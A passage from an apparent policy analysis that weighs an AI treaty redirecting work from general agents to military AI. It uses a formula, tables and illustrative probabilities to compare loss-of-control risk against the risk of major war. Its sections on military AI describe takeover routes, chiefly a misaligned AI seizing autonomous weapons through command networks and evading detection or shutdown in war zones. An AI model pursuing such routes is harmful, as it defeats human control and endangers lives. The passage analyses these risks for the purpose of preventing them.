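The group that gave the lower estimates of AI risk was therefore also further off on this test of AI progress. This suggests that any danger may come sooner than these forecasters assumed, perhaps within the first decade of a treaty. Their risk estimates could still be right, since AI could advance quickly and remain under control.

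### The comparison as a formula

The test for redirection, that it should remove more expected harm than it adds, can be written as a formula. Let *L*₀ and *L*₁ be the chances of losing control over a decade without and with redirection, and *W*₀ and *W*₁ the chances of a major war. If losing control counts as 1 unit of harm and a major war as *w* units, redirection helps when:

*L*₀ − *L*₁ > *w*(*W*₁ − *W*₀)

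These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any forecast. Suppose redirection cuts the risk of losing control from 10 to 4 per cent but raises the risk of major war from 5 to 8 per cent, and that a major war is 0.3 times as bad as losing control. The benefit is 6 points and the added harm is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 points. On these assumptions redirection is clearly worthwhile. With the same probabilities, a major war would have to be more than twice as bad as losing control to reverse the result.

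If the permitted race keeps general agents advancing, because armies develop them for hacking and planning, the risk of losing control might fall by only half a point. Redirection would then do harm, because it raises the other risk by 0.9 points. To break even, it must cut the risk of losing control by 0.9 points, or 15 per cent of the hoped-for 6. The deal can therefore remain worthwhile even if the permitted race advances general AI a good deal, but not if it advances general AI almost as much as an unrestricted race would, which an exemption for cyber offence might allow.

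Automated weapons could raise the risk of war between great powers by leaving diplomats less time to calm a crisis. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes one route to such a war, in which a smaller war breaks out, great powers join on opposite sides, the conflict escalates towards a direct clash, and attempts to calm it fail. Suppose a decade brings 20 smaller wars that matter to the great powers, that they take opposite sides in half of them, that 5 per cent of those escalate, and that diplomacy fails in a tenth of the escalating cases. The risk is then about 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. If automated weapons raise the failure rate of diplomacy to 16 per cent, the risk becomes 8 per cent. An automatic pause in firing could lower that failure rate, so modest rules for the permitted race could remove much of the added risk.

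### Changing the weights and the starting risk

A weight of 0.3 would be about right if losing control killed everyone now alive and a major war killed 2.4 billion people. Someone who also counts all future generations would give war a much lower weight, because humanity would probably recover from it. Someone who thinks that losing control might leave most people alive but powerless would give war a higher one. The table shows the net benefit of redirection in points, with the risk of war still rising by 3:

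| Fall in the risk of losing control | War weighted at 0.05 | War weighted at 0.3 | War weighted at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | +5.85 | +5.1 | +3 |
| 2 points | +1.85 | +1.1 | −1 |
| 0.5 points | +0.35 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

The result is just as sensitive to the starting risk. The example assumes a 10 per cent chance of losing control within ten years, but Grace's respondents gave a mean of 14.4 per cent for extinction or disempowerment within a century. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 1.5 per cent a decade. Cutting it by 60 per cent, as redirection does in the example, would remove 0.9 points, the same as the risk it adds. The median answer of 5 per cent implies only 0.5 per cent a decade, in which case redirection would add more risk than it removed. However, the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly. A person who expects superintelligence by 2035 would put most of the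 century's risk in the next few years.

The tournament figures avoid this problem because they use one period and one definition for both risks. In the example, redirection also raises the risk of war by 60 per cent. Applied to the superforecasters' estimates, these percentages would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1.3 percentage points and raise that of a nuclear catastrophe by 2.4. Redirection would then do harm if the two catastrophes were equally bad, but would help if a nuclear catastrophe were about half as bad as an AI one, or less. With the experts' estimates, the AI risk would fall by 7.2 points and the nuclear risk would rise by 4.8, so redirection would help even if the two were equally bad. Some of the AI catastrophes they had in mind would involve misuse rather than loss of control, which makes the reduction in AI risk look larger than it is.

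The formula also leaves out repression. A critic could add a third term for surveillance states, and a supporter could reply that general AI would strengthen those states more than cameras do.

### How the permitted race could raise the risk of losing control

The example treats the two risks as separate, but military AI could also make losing control more likely or more harmful. A misaligned AI trying to use force today would need people to carry out its orders, and they might refuse. If armies build large arsenals that fire without a human order, an AI that broke into the command network could use them directly. A ban that held would remove most of this danger by preventing such an AI from being built. But if the ban failed, the permitted race would have made the failure worse. Armies could reduce the risk by keeping weapons off shared networks and requiring physical keys.

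War could also push armed forces into deploying AI they do not understand. Kempkey and colleagues examine this for civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct war between great powers, of which the world has many. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. They suggest three ways in which such wars could raise the risk of losing control:

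| Link | How it might work | What might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried deployment | Delay costs lives or territory, so commanders skip slow safety work | Commanders may want reliable systems most when a failure could lose the war |
| Wider powers for AI | A state short of officials lets AI handle intelligence, logistics and orders | AI may help the remaining officials supervise instead of replacing them |
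| Harder detection and repair | Inspectors cannot enter a war zone, and many systems interact in unexpected ways | Satellites and public data make war zones easier to observe |

The third link involves separate difficulties. Outsiders may not see that a system is misbehaving. If they do, they may not be able to tell the AI's actions from an enemy's. Even if they identify the cause, there may be nobody with both the legal authority and the physical access to shut the system down.

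Kempkey and colleagues call this the "most speculative" part of their paper and say there is little direct evidence for it. They decline to give numbers and do not discuss redirection. All three links require the warring parties to obtain highly capable AI. Under an effective ban, those parties would have only narrow systems and older general models, so the links would be weaker than in an open race.

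People can lose control in a lesser sense with much simpler systems. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a government loses some control whenever its automated defences start a battle it did not want, even if no AI has gained any power. They add that control exists at several levels. A navy could lose control of a drone squadron while its government still controlled the war. These losses belong in the comparison, but should carry much less weight than humanity permanently losing its say over its future.

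Mistrust may be the most important link between the two risks. Drone incidents and intrusions could convince each side that the other is cheating on the ban, until one of them leaves and rushes back to work on general AI. Suppose that after such a collapse the decade's risk of losing control is 12 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the states had never made a deal. If *b* is the chance of collapse, the expected risk with redirection is 4 + 8*b* per cent, and redirection lowers the risk by 6 − 8*b* points. With an even chance of collapse, the reduction is 2 points, still more than the 0.9 points of added risk from the military systems. Redirection stops being worthwhile once the chance of collapse passes about 64 per cent.

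### Two races or one

The example also assumes that the deal causes the whole rise in the risk of war. If armed forces would race just as hard without a deal, the risk of major war is 8 per cent either way, and the deal leaves one race instead of two. In the formula, redirection then adds no risk of war, so even a half-point fall in the risk of losing control would justify it.

Redirection might even reduce the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race to superintelligence would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. If ending the general race lowered the risk of major war from 8 to 7 per cent, redirection would reduce both risks in the comparison and be the better option however they were weighted.

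The truth probably lies between these cases, since a ban on general agents would free some money, chips and engineers for military work. Suppose a share *x* of the 3-point rise would happen anyway. Redirection then adds 0.9(1 − *x*) points of risk. In the pessimistic case, where the risk of losing control falls by only half a point, redirection still helps if *x* is more than about 0.44. A supporter of redirection therefore has to show that much of the military race would go ahead without the deal, but doesn't have to show that military AI is safe. It is easier to argue that drone programmes would go ahead anyway, because armies want drones as a result of the war in Ukraine, than to argue the same for programmes that governments would start only because a treaty had banned general agents.
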